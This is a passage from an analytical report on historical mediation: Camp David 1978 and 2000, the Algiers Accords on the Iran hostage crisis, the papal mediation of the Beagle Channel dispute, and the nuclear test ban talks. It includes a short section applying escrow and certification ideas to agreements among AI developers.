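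Carter intended to hold back any American proposal until Begin and Sadat had explored their differences face to face. The direct talks went badly. On 6 September Sadat presented a demanding Egyptian paper, but he had privately given Carter three typed pages of concessions he was prepared to make later. Begin, who knew nothing of those pages, told Carter the next morning that the paper "smacks of a victorious state dictating peace to the defeated." The three leaders met for about three hours that day and two more in the evening. Carter called the discussions "very, very bitter", and by the end Sadat saw no reason to continue, according to the U.S. State Department's *Draft Summary of Meetings*, a day-by-day chronology with extracts from the memoirs.

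Carter asked Begin and Sadat to stay and let him use his influence. From then on he met them separately, mediating on foot between cabins. The chronology lists no further negotiation among the three leaders, and Begin and Sadat visited each other only on the last evening.

Carter also took over the drafting, telling each leader on 8 September that the Americans would write a proposal. The idea may have come from the Israeli delegation. *Witnesses of Peace*, in The Cairo Review, credits Israel's attorney general, Aharon Barak (no relation to the later prime minister), who wanted to get around another rigid proposal from his own side. Simmons (2022) traces the method, known as the single negotiating text, to the negotiation scholar Roger Fisher.

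The Americans gave their draft to the Israelis on the afternoon of 10 September and argued over it with them until three in the morning. They accepted some of the Israeli changes, rejected others, and took the revised version to Sadat a few hours later. His delegation saw it as a retreat from earlier American positions. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 12 September records the Egyptian official Osama el-Baz complaining that the draft's main obligation was merely to negotiate. The next day Carter went through the text with el-Baz and Aharon Barak for almost eleven hours. By the usual count, the Americans produced 23 drafts before the signing.

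On 15 September Sadat decided to leave. He feared that if he signed a text with Carter and Begin did not, his concessions would become the starting point for the next round of bargaining. This is a general risk of negotiating from a single text, since a party that accepts a draft reveals how far it will go even if the other party never accepts it. Carter persuaded Sadat to stay until Sunday, while William Quandt of the National Security Council staff worked on a speech announcing failure.

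### The Sinai settlements, draft by draft

Sadat insisted that every Israeli settler leave Sinai. Begin told Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, that his right eye would fall out and his right hand fall off before he agreed to dismantle a single settlement.

The first American version implicitly took Sadat's side by leaving only the date of Israeli withdrawal open. On 9 September the diplomat Harold Saunders wrote in *Draft Text Prepared by the Assistant Secretary of State* that the parties had discussed "the timing of withdrawal of all Israeli forces and settlements" and would define it in the peace treaty. Vance added "from Sinai" in the margin, which kept the West Bank settlements out of the clause.

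On 12 September Carter moved Sinai into a separate document, which he wrote himself on a yellow pad. *Draft Framework for a Settlement in Sinai Prepared by President Carter* refers to the time of withdrawal of "Israeli personnel", which could mean soldiers alone or settlers as well. Carter's *Framework for a Settlement in Sinai* shows that he also wrote, and then crossed out, a sentence ruling out preconditions for treaty talks. Sadat asked for two changes, neither about the settlers.

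The Israelis noticed the phrase at once. On 13 September Begin said that Carter had agreed to replace it with a statement that the settlements "would be decided in the peace treaty", according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that evening. Foreign Minister Moshe Dayan suggested a sentence that committed Israel to withdraw only its armed forces. It was now an open question whether the settlers would leave. The next day Carter took a new draft to Sadat, who said he would negotiate when the settlers left but not whether they left.

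Two days later Sadat offered to accept United Nations forces in the settlement area, leave the buildings standing and be flexible about dates, but he insisted that the settlers leave. Carter stopped looking for wording that both leaders could sign. Instead, each would state his position in a letter, and Israel's parliament, the Knesset, would decide whether to remove the settlers.

In Begin, Carter and Sadat's *Letters Accompanying the Documents Agreed to at the Camp David Meeting* (1978), Begin promised a vote, free of party discipline, on whether to remove the settlers if Israel and Egypt agreed on everything else. Sadat wrote that their removal was a precondition for treaty talks and the framework would be void without it. The separate letters let both men sign the framework without Begin promising to remove the settlers or Sadat agreeing that they could stay. The U.S. State Department's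 *Editorial Note* on the last day reports that the Knesset approved the agreements on 28 September by 84 votes to 19.

### Why Egypt accepted an ally of Israel as mediator

Sadat wanted a mediator who could change Israel's position. On the second day he gave Carter a list of the concessions he would make and trusted him to decide when to press the Israelis, according to the Center for Israel Education's *Memorandum of Israeli Delegation Consultation with US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance* (2018). The list also eased the private information problem, because Carter could draft knowing that Sadat's public demands were not final. When the Israeli defence minister, Ezer Weizman, suggested a deal without the Americans, Sadat apparently refused. Brzezinski heard this second-hand and noted it at the time, in a passage that appears in the U.S. State Department's *Constructing Frameworks for Peace*.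 If he was right, Sadat preferred a mediator allied to his opponent to no mediator. A neutral country could have carried messages, but it would have lacked the leverage the United States had as Israel's arms supplier.

The United States was close to Israel, but Carter was personally closer to Sadat. Carter came to see Begin as the obstacle to peace and asked Dayan, Begin's own foreign minister, to help him change Begin's mind. On 15 September he told Sadat that he was determined to write a document the two of them could sign, and that he still hoped Begin would sign it too. If Begin had refused, he would have been alone against Egypt and his main ally, the United States. Camp David is an awkward example of the "biased mediator" in Kydd's model, who shares the interests of the party she advises, because Begin had reason to suspect that Carter shared Sadat's interests.

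Washington could also compensate each side for what it gave up. According to the U.S. State Department's *Draft Memorandum of Conversation*, Vance raised the possibility of a mutual security treaty with Israel, but Dayan personally opposed it because he feared Washington would use it to press Israel for concessions on borders. The airfields were an easier issue because Israel needed bases, but not necessarily in Sinai. Defense Secretary Harold Brown promised to consult Israel about American help in moving two of the Sinai airfields to the Negev desert.

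In 1979 Congress authorised about $4.8 billion in additional aid, much of it as loans. Israel's share was $3 billion, including $800 million in grants for the new airbases, and Egypt's was $1.8 billion. The United States also guaranteed Israel's oil supply, because Israel was giving up wells in Sinai, and promised to consider action if Egypt broke the treaty. When the Soviet Union opposed a United Nations force for Sinai, the United States helped set up a separate multinational one. Carter's successors therefore still had ways to reward both governments for keeping the treaty.

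### What held and what did not

Egypt and Israel signed their treaty in March 1979. Israel finished its withdrawal from Sinai in April 1982, after soldiers dragged out the last settlers who resisted. By then, keeping the agreement had become hard for both countries. Most Arab governments had broken relations with Egypt, and Islamist officers had assassinated Sadat. In June 1982 Israel invaded Lebanon. According to Quandt's history (Brookings, 2016), the invasion showed the limits of the slogan "no more wars". Egypt recalled its ambassador but kept the treaty.

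The agreement on the Palestinians failed. The *Framework for Peace in the Middle East* (1978, United Nations copy) called for the inhabitants of the West Bank and Gaza to elect a self-governing authority for up to five years, while negotiators settled the final status of the territories. The plan depended on Jordan and on Palestinian representatives, but neither had been at Camp David. Jordan stayed out of the talks, and Egypt and Israel could not agree on what autonomy meant. Palestinian self-rule began only after the Oslo Accords of 1993, as the Center for Israel Education (1978) notes beside its copy of the text.

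A dispute over new settlements in the West Bank began before the leaders left Camp David. On the night of 16 September, Carter rejected Begin's offer of a three-month freeze on new settlements. *Note Prepared by President Carter* records that the two then agreed that Israel would establish no new settlements "during the negotiations", and that Begin would state this in a public letter. Carter thought it obvious that this meant the negotiations on the West Bank and Gaza, which could last for years. The next day Begin sent a different text. Carter rejected it but went ahead with the signing that evening without the letter he wanted.

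Begin denied ever promising a long freeze, but Carter maintained for the rest of his life that Begin had. Quandt, who heard Vance's account immediately after the meeting, later wrote that nobody would ever know exactly what the two men said. He also told The Cairo Review that it was a serious American failure to let the parties sign before confirming the commitment. On Sinai, by contrast, each side had written down its position, and a dated vote showed whether Israel had accepted Egypt's condition.

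### July 2000

In 2000, Barak pressed Clinton for a summit. Arafat thought it premature and wanted more preparatory talks, according to *Camp David*, by Robert Malley, who had been on the American team, and Hussein Agha, who had long been close to the Palestinian side. They write that Clinton promised Arafat beforehand not to blame him if the talks failed. When the talks failed, Clinton publicly praised Barak's courage, and most people concluded that Arafat was at fault.

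Malley and Agha blame all three delegations. Barak had put off interim steps that Israel owed the Palestinians, to save his political capital for a final deal, and the Palestinians took this as bad faith. He told nobody his real limits, not even Clinton. The Palestinians never accepted the American ideas or made a coherent counterproposal.

In 2000, the Americans failed to keep the negotiations focused on a written text. They produced a draft in the first days but withdrew it when the parties objected. After that, the Palestinians received Israeli ideas orally, usually presented as American suggestions. Under a "no-surprise rule", the Americans had agreed to share their own ideas with Israel first, and Barak used the rule to argue against proposals he thought went too far. Clinton's team would then present an Israeli position as final, Arafat would reject it, and Barak would allow something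 better. Arafat could reasonably conclude that waiting would bring a better offer.

Aaron David Miller, another member of the team, wrote in *Why America Fails as Peacemaker in Middle East* (2005) that many American officials, himself included, had "acted as Israel's attorney". In a passage that CounterPunch (2005) quotes, he added that American policy had lost its independence because officials cleared everything with Israel first. Miller did not want the United States to distance itself from Israel. At a seminar that Guttman (2005) reported in *U.S. accused of pro-Israel bias at 2000 Camp David*, he said that Henry Kissinger, Carter and James Baker had all won Israel's trust and produced agreements. He complained that the Clinton team did not use that trust to push Israel.

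Dennis Ross, who had led the team, answered Malley and Agha in a published exchange, *Camp David* (Ross, Grinstein and colleagues, 2001). He accepted much of their account but objected that it left out Arafat's mistakes and made it seem that only Barak had failed to keep commitments. He said Arafat brought no ideas to the summit and denied that the ancient Jewish Temple had stood in Jerusalem. Barak was harsher in *An Interview with Ehud Barak* (The New York Review of Books), saying that Arafat "just kept saying 'no' to every offer" and accusing him of secretly planning Israel's demise.

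All of these men were defending or regretting their own conduct, and they disagree less about the narrower facts than their tone suggests. Ross and Malley both describe a Palestinian delegation that offered little. That does not excuse poor American mediation, which may have been partly responsible, since Arafat had little reason to reveal his limits to a team that shared its ideas with Israel first.

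### Why the results differed

The charge of bias against the Americans in 2000 is weaker than it looks, because in 1978 they also showed their draft to Israel first and changed it before the Egyptians saw it. But Carter kept control of the text, rejected Israeli amendments and was willing to leave Begin isolated. Clinton's team let Barak's objections determine what it could propose. Both mediators were close to Israel, but only Carter made much use of that relationship against Israel's wishes.

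Carter was also better prepared in 1978 than Clinton was in 2000. He had months of American diplomacy behind him and a private list of Sadat's concessions, while Clinton knew neither side's limits. But better drafting might not have saved the talks in 2000. That December, Clinton finally read his own terms aloud to both delegations. Barak's government accepted them with reservations, and Arafat replied with reservations that Ross considered a rejection. This is an imperfect test of the method, because by then an uprising had begun, Barak was facing an election and Clinton had less than a month left in office.

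The issues were much harder in 2000. Lawrence Wright argues in The Cairo Review (2019) that nothing insoluble stood between Egypt and Israel in 1978. Israel could return a thinly populated desert in exchange for peace, with demilitarised zones to protect it and American money for new airfields. Barak and Arafat had to settle Jerusalem, the return of refugees and the borders of a Palestinian state, largely the questions that Carter had persuaded Sadat to postpone. Sadat and Begin had only written contradictory letters about Jerusalem in 1978.

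The 1978 summit is a better test of this explanation than the comparison with 2000. The same leaders, with the same mediator and drafting method, produced an agreement on Sinai that held and one on the Palestinians that did not. Bias, preparation and Carter's skill cannot explain that difference, because they were the same for both. The difficulty of the issues could explain it, but so could the absence of the Palestinians and Jordan, and we cannot separate these causes by comparing the two agreements.

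The leaders' positions at home also mattered. Begin had the support of 70 of the Knesset's 120 members, and a free vote let him get votes from the opposition as well. Sadat could and did overrule his own officials, and his foreign minister resigned in protest after the signing. Barak left for Camp David after three parties had quit his coalition. The day before the summit opened, his opponents won a no-confidence vote by 54 to 52, but they needed 61 votes to bring him down. Arafat did not think he could give up Muslim claims in Jerusalem without wider Arab support, which the Americans had done little to arrange. Even if the two men had signed, Barak probably could not have got the agreement through the Knesset, and Clinton would have left office before he could do much to enforce it.

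## Algeria and the Holy See: mediators without power over the parties

At Camp David, the United States could offer new airbases to Israel and aid to Egypt. Algeria had nothing comparable to offer or withhold when it mediated between the United States and Iran in 1980 and 1981. Neither did the Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church, when it mediated between Argentina and Chile from late 1978 to 1984. Both mediations ended in agreements, Algeria's after eleven weeks and the Holy See's after almost six years.

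### Why Iran and the United States accepted Algeria

On 4 November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, after President Carter let the deposed Shah into the United States for medical treatment. They took the staff hostage, and 52 of them were held for 444 days. Carter froze Iranian assets in the United States and in American banks abroad. Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, refused to negotiate for most of a year. The United States tried various official and unofficial intermediaries, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian (2020). Missions by the UN Secretary-General and a UN commission failed. In April 1980 an American rescue attempt also failed in the Iranian desert, and eight people died.

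In September Khomeini named four conditions for releasing the hostages. The United States had to return the Shah's wealth, cancel its claims against Iran, unfreeze Iran's assets and promise not to interfere in Iranian affairs. Iran's parliament approved the conditions on 2 November, and the next day Algeria told Washington that Iran would negotiate through Algerian good offices.

Algeria had no leverage of its own, but the United States did. In ADST's oral history *The Iran Hostage Crisis* (2022), Mark Feldman, a State Department lawyer who drafted the claims agreement, credits the freeze on Iranian assets with forcing Iran to negotiate. He puts their value at around $9 billion. Iran also needed money to fight Iraq, which had invaded in September.

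Either government could have found grounds to call Algeria biased. It was close to the Soviet Union ideologically and militarily but sold its oil mainly to the United States and Europe, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Algeria was apt choice as intermediary on hostages*. Its revolutionary past gave it standing in Tehran. Algeria had also mediated a 1975 border treaty between Iran and Iraq, although Iraq renounced it shortly before invading Iran.

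### Carrying messages and choosing a form

Foreign Minister Mohamed-Seddik Benyahia led the Algerian team. Its other members were the Algerian ambassadors in Tehran and Washington and the head of Algeria's central bank, whose expertise mattered because much of the dispute was about money. The team worked with the Americans and the Iranians separately. The reporter Elizabeth Colton, who followed the two ambassadors on their flights, recalls in the Stimson Center's *Lessons Learned Covering the Iran Hostage Crisis* that they left Washington on 31 December 1980 and flew to Iran the next day with messages from their meetings. The ambassadors described themselves to her as "messengers" and "unbiased interpreters".

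The Algerians also did more than carry messages. *40 Years Later* (Chikhaoui, 2021), an Algerian account, credits them with narrowing the subjects under negotiation and reducing the two sides' differences. This made them mediators, although Iran had asked only for good offices.

Iran and the United States disagreed most over money. In December Iran agreed to arbitrate American claims but demanded a deposit of $24 billion, supposedly to cover its frozen assets and the wealth that the Shah had taken. Carter ignored the demands he could not meet. He invited an Algerian delegation to Washington and then sent Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher to Algiers with a team that stayed until the end of Carter's term. American lawyers had prepared a 25-page draft on arbitration before the talks began. The final claims agreement ran to less than four pages, partly because a hostile revolutionary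 government had to understand and accept it.

None of Iran's quarrelling factions wanted to be known at home for compromising with the United States, according to Time's *Hostage Breakthrough*. Some Iranian officials preferred to call Algeria a "guarantor". When the talks stalled over the value of the frozen assets, the Algerians proposed replacing the usual bilateral agreement with an Algerian declaration listing each country's promises.

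The American and Iranian governments never signed the same page. In *Statement of Adherence on the United States-Iran Agreement*, Carter (1981) accepted the terms on 19 January. His acceptance would take effect once Iran had made an equivalent statement and Algeria had received both. Christopher signed at the American ambassador's residence in Algiers, and the Iranians signed separately. Iranian officials could tell their public that they had given their word to Algeria.

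Chikhaoui calls the promises "independent obligations", which describes how they were signed better than it describes their legal effect. The preamble in the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *General Declaration* (1981) describes them as "interdependent commitments". Carter's statement also made the accompanying undertakings legally binding between the United States and Iran. The Algerian declaration let Iran avoid a joint signature without weakening either government's obligations to the other.

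### How hostages and money changed hands

Iran would not free the hostages on the strength of an American promise to pay, and the United States would not pay first and hope. The Algiers Accords solved this with two devices. In escrow, a third party holds something valuable and hands it over only after an agreed event. In certification, a third party declares whether that event has happened. The terms in Trans-Lex's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) set out the following sequence:

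1. The United States moves Iranian gold, securities and bank deposits to the Bank of England, which holds them in the name of Algeria's central bank.
2. Once the account contains $7.955 billion, Algeria's central bank notifies the three governments, and Iran must immediately let the 52 hostages leave.
3. The Algerian government certifies to its central bank that all 52 have safely left Iran.
4. Algeria's central bank tells the Bank of England to pay out. It sends $3.667 billion to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to repay loans from groups of banks with American members. It keeps $1.418 billion in escrow for other debts to American banks and disputed sums. Iran receives the rest, about $2.87 billion.
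5. The United States lifts its trade sanctions and withdraws its case against Iran at the International Court of Justice.

Until Algeria certified the hostages' departure, either side could withdraw on 72 hours' notice. The money went back to the United States if Iran withdrew, or if the United States gave notice and the 72 hours passed without a certificate. But if the hostages left during those 72 hours, Iran still received its money, so the United States could not cancel the deal while the hostages' plane was in the air.

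The Accords thus eased the commitment problem differently for each side. Iran still had to decide whether to release the hostages, but it could collect nothing until all of them had left. The United States no longer controlled the escrowed money, because the Bank of England held it and only Algeria's central bank could order its release. Both sides had to trust Algeria to certify truthfully, which was easier than trusting each other, partly because a false certificate would have been exposed within hours, when the 52 hostages failed to arrive.

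The exchange was difficult to carry out. American officials had to gather some $8 billion overnight. Lawyers worked in the White House Cabinet Room on the eve of Ronald Reagan's inauguration, and Carter intervened to move billions of dollars when the telex codes from American banks failed. Iran then kept the hostages' plane on the ground until Reagan became president at noon on 20 January 1981. The Accords required Iran to act "immediately", but Washington's main remedy for a delay of a few hours was to call off the whole exchange.

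### The claims tribunal

American companies and investors had filed hundreds of lawsuits against Iran, and many had obtained court orders tying up its frozen assets. Feldman calls these orders "a two-edged sword", because they put pressure on Iran but also made the assets harder to return. Iran wanted the lawsuits to end, but the claimants would then need another way to get paid, and an Iranian promise alone would have been worth little.

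The Accords moved the claims to a new tribunal in The Hague. Each government appointed three of the tribunal's nine members, and those six chose the other three. Its decisions were final, and a winner could enforce an award against either government in the courts of any country.

The tribunal also had a fund to pay its awards. As the United States released Iranian deposits from banks on American soil, half of each transfer went into a security account until the balance reached $1 billion. Algeria's central bank held this account too, as escrow agent, and could use it only for the tribunal's awards, under the agreement in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (1981). Iran had to top up the account whenever the balance fell below $500 million, and only these top-ups depended on its goodwill.

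After the hostages were home, the United States also had to end the lawsuits and transfer the remaining deposits within months, under a new president who had not negotiated the deal. On Reagan's first full day in office, a State Department spokesman said that the administration would study the agreements before committing itself to them. Algeria was "deeply concerned" and asked for an explanation, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Algeria* (1981). The new secretary of state, Alexander Haig, answered the same day that the administration fully intended to carry out American obligations. Algeria could not have punished the United States for refusing, but it had good reason to ask because Iran and the United States had both made their promises to Algeria.

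The Supreme Court later upheld the orders that put the Accords into effect in the United States. Feldman considers the outcome a success because the hostages came home without a ransom and American banks, investors and contractors recovered billions. Sick, in *The Carter Administration*, emphasises that Iran got back only a fraction of its money. The agreement did not reconcile the two countries, and Feldman traces their present hostility directly to the hostage crisis. The United States also pledged never to intervene in Iran's internal affairs, a promise that could not be secured through escrow.

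### Argentina rejects a binding award

Argentina and Chile disagreed about where the Beagle Channel, at the southern tip of South America, ended. An 1881 treaty gave Chile the islands south of the channel and Argentina those in the Atlantic, but it did not specify where the channel ended, so the barren islands of Picton, Nueva and Lennox could belong to either country. They became more valuable in the twentieth century, as the law of the sea extended coastal states' rights from three miles offshore to as many as 200. Both governments also believed there was oil nearby.

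In 1971 Argentina and Chile agreed to binding arbitration by the British Crown. Five judges from the International Court of Justice heard the case, and in May 1977 Britain announced an award that gave all three islands to Chile. Argentina had nine months to comply. In January 1978 it declared the award void, partly because the judges had included provisions on the Straits of Magellan, which the parties had not submitted to arbitration.

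Direct talks failed that autumn. Chile proposed going to the International Court of Justice, and Argentina signalled that it would treat this as a cause for war. Chile then suggested mediation. On 12 December the two foreign ministers agreed within minutes that the Pope should mediate, but Argentina's military junta overruled its president the same day. *The Beagle crisis revisited, 1978*, Arraes's study based on Brazilian diplomatic papers, describes the next ten days as the most dangerous of the dispute. According to one report, Argentina planned to invade the islands on 22 December and postponed the attack for a day because of bad weather. On the morning of the 23rd, Pope John Paul II told both governments that he was sending an envoy.

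In *The Vatican Mediation of the Beagle Channel Dispute*, Laudy interviewed negotiators from Chile and Argentina and found that the two countries wanted different things from a mediator. Chile wanted someone with enough influence to restrain Argentina and enough respect for law to take Britain's arbitration award seriously. Argentina wanted someone neutral, by which it meant someone who would ignore the award. It would have considered a mediator who started from the award biased, though Chile would have considered him fair. Both countries accepted the Pope because he had no interest in the islands and nearly all their people were Catholic.

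The United States was not a serious candidate to mediate because it had suspended arms sales to both governments over human rights and had little influence with either. But the American ambassador in Chile warned the Vatican that an invasion was imminent, which may have led the Pope to intervene a few critical days earlier.

### Cardinal Samorè's mission

The envoy, Cardinal Antonio Samorè, arrived on 26 December and crossed the Andes four times in less than two weeks. At first he offered only good offices. He took care to spend as much time with Chile's president, Augusto Pinochet, as with Argentina's, Jorge Videla, though he had little left to discuss in Chile after his first meeting. Argentina wanted the mediation to start from the premise that the award was void, and Chile refused. Samorè carried proposals back and forth and eventually wrote some himself.

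On 8 January 1979 the two foreign ministers met in Uruguay to sign the Act of Montevideo, in which their countries asked the Pope to mediate. Samorè waited until then to show them an additional passage in which both countries renounced force and agreed to withdraw their troops, because he feared that hard-liners in the Argentine military would reject the whole agreement if they saw it in advance. The Argentines deliberated for some time and accepted. If they had trusted the mediator less, the surprise might have led them to reject the agreement.

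Every negotiator Laudy interviewed thought the two countries would have gone to war that southern summer if the Pope had not intervened. Evidence of an invasion order supports this view, although participants in a famous mediation may exaggerate its importance.

### Separate hearings and an unanswered proposal

The mediation began in Rome in May 1979. Samorè asked each delegation for papers setting out its case, then questioned the delegations separately. He promised that no concession would be binding before a final treaty, and his team removed inflammatory language from proposals before passing them on. He began with easier subjects such as navigation and fishing, and kept Antarctica and the Straits of Magellan off the agenda. He also told the Chileans not to raise maritime rights in the early talks. Francisco Orrego, one of the Chilean negotiators, believes Samorè probably told the Argentines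 not to raise their hopes of obtaining islands.

Samorè acted as what Laudy describes as "a kind of informational escrow", holding what each side told him and passing on very little, so that neither could exploit the other's candour. This might have solved the problem if the two sides had only been concealing terms they could both accept, but there were no such terms. Chile would rather have gone to court and risked war than give up part of the islands, and Argentina would rather have fought than receive none. Samorè twice asked for comprehensive proposals and drafted one of his own, but by September 1980 the two positions were still far apart.

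On 12 December 1980 the Pope presented his own proposal. Chile would keep all the islands. Argentina would receive navigation rights and limited facilities on the islands, and the two countries would share the resources of a large "Sea of Peace" to the east and southeast. Chile accepted within a month. Argentina never formally replied, but in March 1981 it sent a note raising serious objections, above all that it would get no islands. Negotiators from both countries thought the arrangements for sharing the sea were probably unworkable.

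For the next three years the mediation did little more than keep the peace. In 1981 Argentina arrested Chilean officials and closed the border, and Chile arrested Argentine officials in return. Samorè set aside the question of the islands, and after an appeal from the Pope both countries released their prisoners. In 1982 Argentina announced that it would not extend a treaty that allowed Chile to take disputes to the International Court of Justice. This might have pushed Chile to sue before the treaty expired. Samorè spent about nine months on the problem, until the parties agreed to extend the treaty for this dispute alone.

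The Holy See had some influence over the governments of Argentina and Chile. Samorè publicly criticised their leaders for intransigence, and the Church later organised peace rallies, pilgrimages and special masses. Laudy therefore calls the Pope "a neutral mediator with leverage". The Pope could make it embarrassing for Argentina to go to war or reject his proposal outright, but he could not make Argentina accept it. Both publics were overwhelmingly Catholic, an advantage the Vatican does not have in its recent meetings on AI.

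### The treaty of 1984

Argentina's defeat in the 1982 Falklands War discredited the junta. In July 1983, while the junta was still in office, a Chilean negotiator and an Argentine ambassador met in The Hague and wrote an informal paper that simplified the Pope's proposal. Argentina would give up its claim to the islands and its facilities on them. Chile would accept a narrow belt of territorial sea and give up its share of the resources in Argentine waters. Both governments allowed talks on this basis.

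Raúl Alfonsín, who had promised to end the dispute, became president of Argentina that December. The delegations now negotiated mostly with each other and mostly in South America. In June 1984 the Vatican's secretary of state, Cardinal Agostino Casaroli, made what he called its last proposal, and both sides accepted. Argentine voters approved the treaty in a non-binding referendum, and the foreign ministers signed it on 29 November. *A Bottle of Wisdom, a Barrel of Prudence* (Muzas, 2023) notes that Chile and Argentina were still at peace four decades later.

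Participants criticised the Vatican more for its methods and judgement than for taking sides. Marcelo Delpech, who led the Argentine delegation at the end, thought the separate meetings had kept the two teams from learning to communicate. An earlier Argentine negotiator, General Ricardo Echeverry Boneo, wanted several papal proposals instead of one. Orrego believes the mediators misread Argentina in 1980 and expected it to accept the Pope's proposal. Argentina objected to the substance of that proposal, which gave Chile every island, just as the British award had given Chile the three in dispute. Argentina nevertheless stayed in the mediation, so the Pope kept his role despite the unwelcome proposal.

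### Why one agreement took eleven weeks and the other almost six years

By November 1980 Iran and the United States each had something that the other valued more than its holder did. They lacked a way to make the exchange safely and without appearing to compromise, and Algeria could quickly provide one.

Mediation alone could not have produced a Beagle Channel treaty in 1980, because Chile and Argentina both wanted the same islands. Cardinal Samorè's discretion and patience could keep the talks going until one side's aims changed, and the Pope could wait because he faced no elections. The settlement then depended on the Falklands War and a change of government in Buenos Aires, events a mediator can't plan for.

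The British award and the 1984 treaty both left Picton, Nueva and Lennox to Chile. The award was legally binding from the start, but Argentina repudiated it within nine months. The treaty lasted. By 1984 an elected Argentine government wanted a settlement, and its negotiators had obtained rights at sea that the arbitrators had no authority to trade for the islands. The tribunal in The Hague also issued binding decisions, but it had a billion dollars to pay its awards, whereas the British arbitrators held nothing of Argentina's that they could give to Chile.

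### Escrow and certification in AI agreements

Developers could use similar escrow arrangements to support a rule on incident notices. Each would deposit money with a bank in a third country and lose the deposit if an agreed evaluator certified that the developer had concealed an incident. In the earlier hypothetical, where giving notice cost $50 million and concealment had a 10 percent chance of discovery, the deposit alone would make honesty cheaper only if it exceeded $500 million. Escrow ensures that a developer pays if someone discovers the breach, but it does not make discovery more likely.

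A promise not to do something is also harder to certify. Algeria had to confirm one public event on one day. An evaluator certifying that no company is secretly training a more capable model has to keep looking for years, with access that both the United States and China accept, and may still be wrong.

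## The nuclear test ban: one subject negotiated in four formats

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain spent five years arguing about how to check compliance with a nuclear test ban. They negotiated in four formats: a conference of scientists in 1958, a three-power diplomatic conference, a committee of eighteen nations from 1962, and a short meeting in Moscow in July 1963 that produced a treaty. The subject and the main parties stayed the same, which makes it easier to see what each format contributed.

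Public pressure for a ban grew after 1954, when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one crew member. Other countries can usually detect tests in the air because the debris drifts across borders. An explosion deep underground may release no debris, so foreign governments can detect it only by its seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. To prove that a tremor was a test, inspectors would have to visit the site and find radioactive material. The US feared that without such visits the Soviet Union could test in secret, while the Soviet government suspected that the inspectors would be spies.

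### The Conference of Experts, 1958

President Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts in April 1958. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, first objected that a ban was a political matter, then agreed to the meeting. Eisenhower had called such studies "necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (comprehensive test ban treaty), the Soviets took this to mean that a ban would follow and the experts would work out the details, while the Americans meant that the experts would find out whether a ban was feasible.

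The scientists met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. A single Western team from the United States, Britain, France and Canada faced separate delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania, though Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* described the meeting as in effect a conference between the Soviet Union and the West. The United Nations supplied the building and staff. Jacobson and Stein's *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966) found no evidence that the Secretary-General or his representative influenced the basic course of the talks.

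US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the American experts to treat their work as "a purely scientific technical job" and expected them to need no political guidance. The only American diplomats present were junior advisers. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, who never spoke in the formal sessions but clearly helped determine the Eastern position.

The Americans soon needed guidance from Washington on how large a secret test the United States could tolerate, because no network could identify every explosion. Washington had not decided, but the scientists still had to choose among three networks with very different capabilities. The table gives Western estimates of how each would perform on underground tests. A kiloton is the explosive force of 1,000 tons of TNT.

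| Proposed by | Control posts | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet delegation | 100 to 110 | Identify 5% of explosions at 1 kiloton, 50% at 5 and 90% at 20 |
| Two American scientists | About 650 | Identify 90% of explosions at 1 kiloton |
| Sir William Penney of Britain | About 170, plus ships | Recognise about 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, but few at 1 kiloton |

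James Fisk, who led the Western team, suggested a report that described all three networks and their limitations. His Soviet counterpart, Yevgeni Fedorov, would accept a report on only one network. Fisk tried for days to find out from Washington whether Penney's network posed an acceptable risk but got no answer, and on 11 August the two sides agreed to recommend it anyway. They left other disputes open. The Western scientists refused to discuss who would staff the posts, because they considered the question political. The report stated that an international body "can send an inspection group" to an unidentified event, but not whether the country concerned could refuse.

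The experts also had very little evidence for their findings on underground tests. The United States had conducted only one deep underground explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test of 1957, and the experts extrapolated from it to explosions of every size.

The conference did lead to talks between diplomats. The day after it closed, Eisenhower proposed formal negotiations and offered to suspend American tests for a year once they began. The suspension lasted almost three years.

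### Three powers and new seismic data

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks in Geneva on 31 October 1958 and adopted four articles of a treaty before Christmas. On 5 January 1959 the American delegate, James Wadsworth, presented measurements from underground tests in Nevada the previous October. The experts had relied mainly on the ground's first movement to recognise an explosion. An explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, whereas an earthquake usually pulls it inward in some. The measurements showed that this first movement was harder to read at a distance than the experts had thought. The Americans now believed that Penney's network would work reliably only above about 20 kilotons, instead of 5. In 1958 the experts had expected 20 to 100 earthquakes a year to be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist,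 told Congress that the number was probably between 700 and 3,000.

Tsarapkin, now the chief Soviet delegate, refused to discuss the data. He argued that scientists could always discover something new and that political negotiations needed a fixed basis. The Americans made matters worse by offering no proposal to deal with the problem. Jacobson and Stein found that several State Department officials doubted the US agencies could agree on a reasonable one. Wadsworth later wrote that the data "spread a pall over the negotiations from which they never completely recovered".

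An even more damaging American finding was that, in theory, setting off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity would make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. In 1958 the physicist Hans Bethe had presented a paper to the experts arguing that nobody could muffle an underground explosion enough to hide it. In late 1959 he returned to Geneva with Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation to explain how it could be done. The Soviet scientists eventually accepted the theory but said that nobody had shown it would work in practice. The technical working group could not agree on a joint statement, so it attached separate Soviet, British and American statements to its report.

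The diplomats still narrowed some differences. The US stopped insisting that a ban depend on progress in other areas of disarmament. The Soviet Union agreed to four or five foreign staff at each control post, up from one or two. The N.Z. Press Association's *Deadlock at Geneva* reported that it would not accept posts with international staff, even in India, Sweden or Mexico. In February 1960 the US proposed to allow underground tests below seismic magnitude 4.75, with about twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviets accepted the threshold on condition that everyone also suspend smaller tests, but they did not say how many inspections they would accept.

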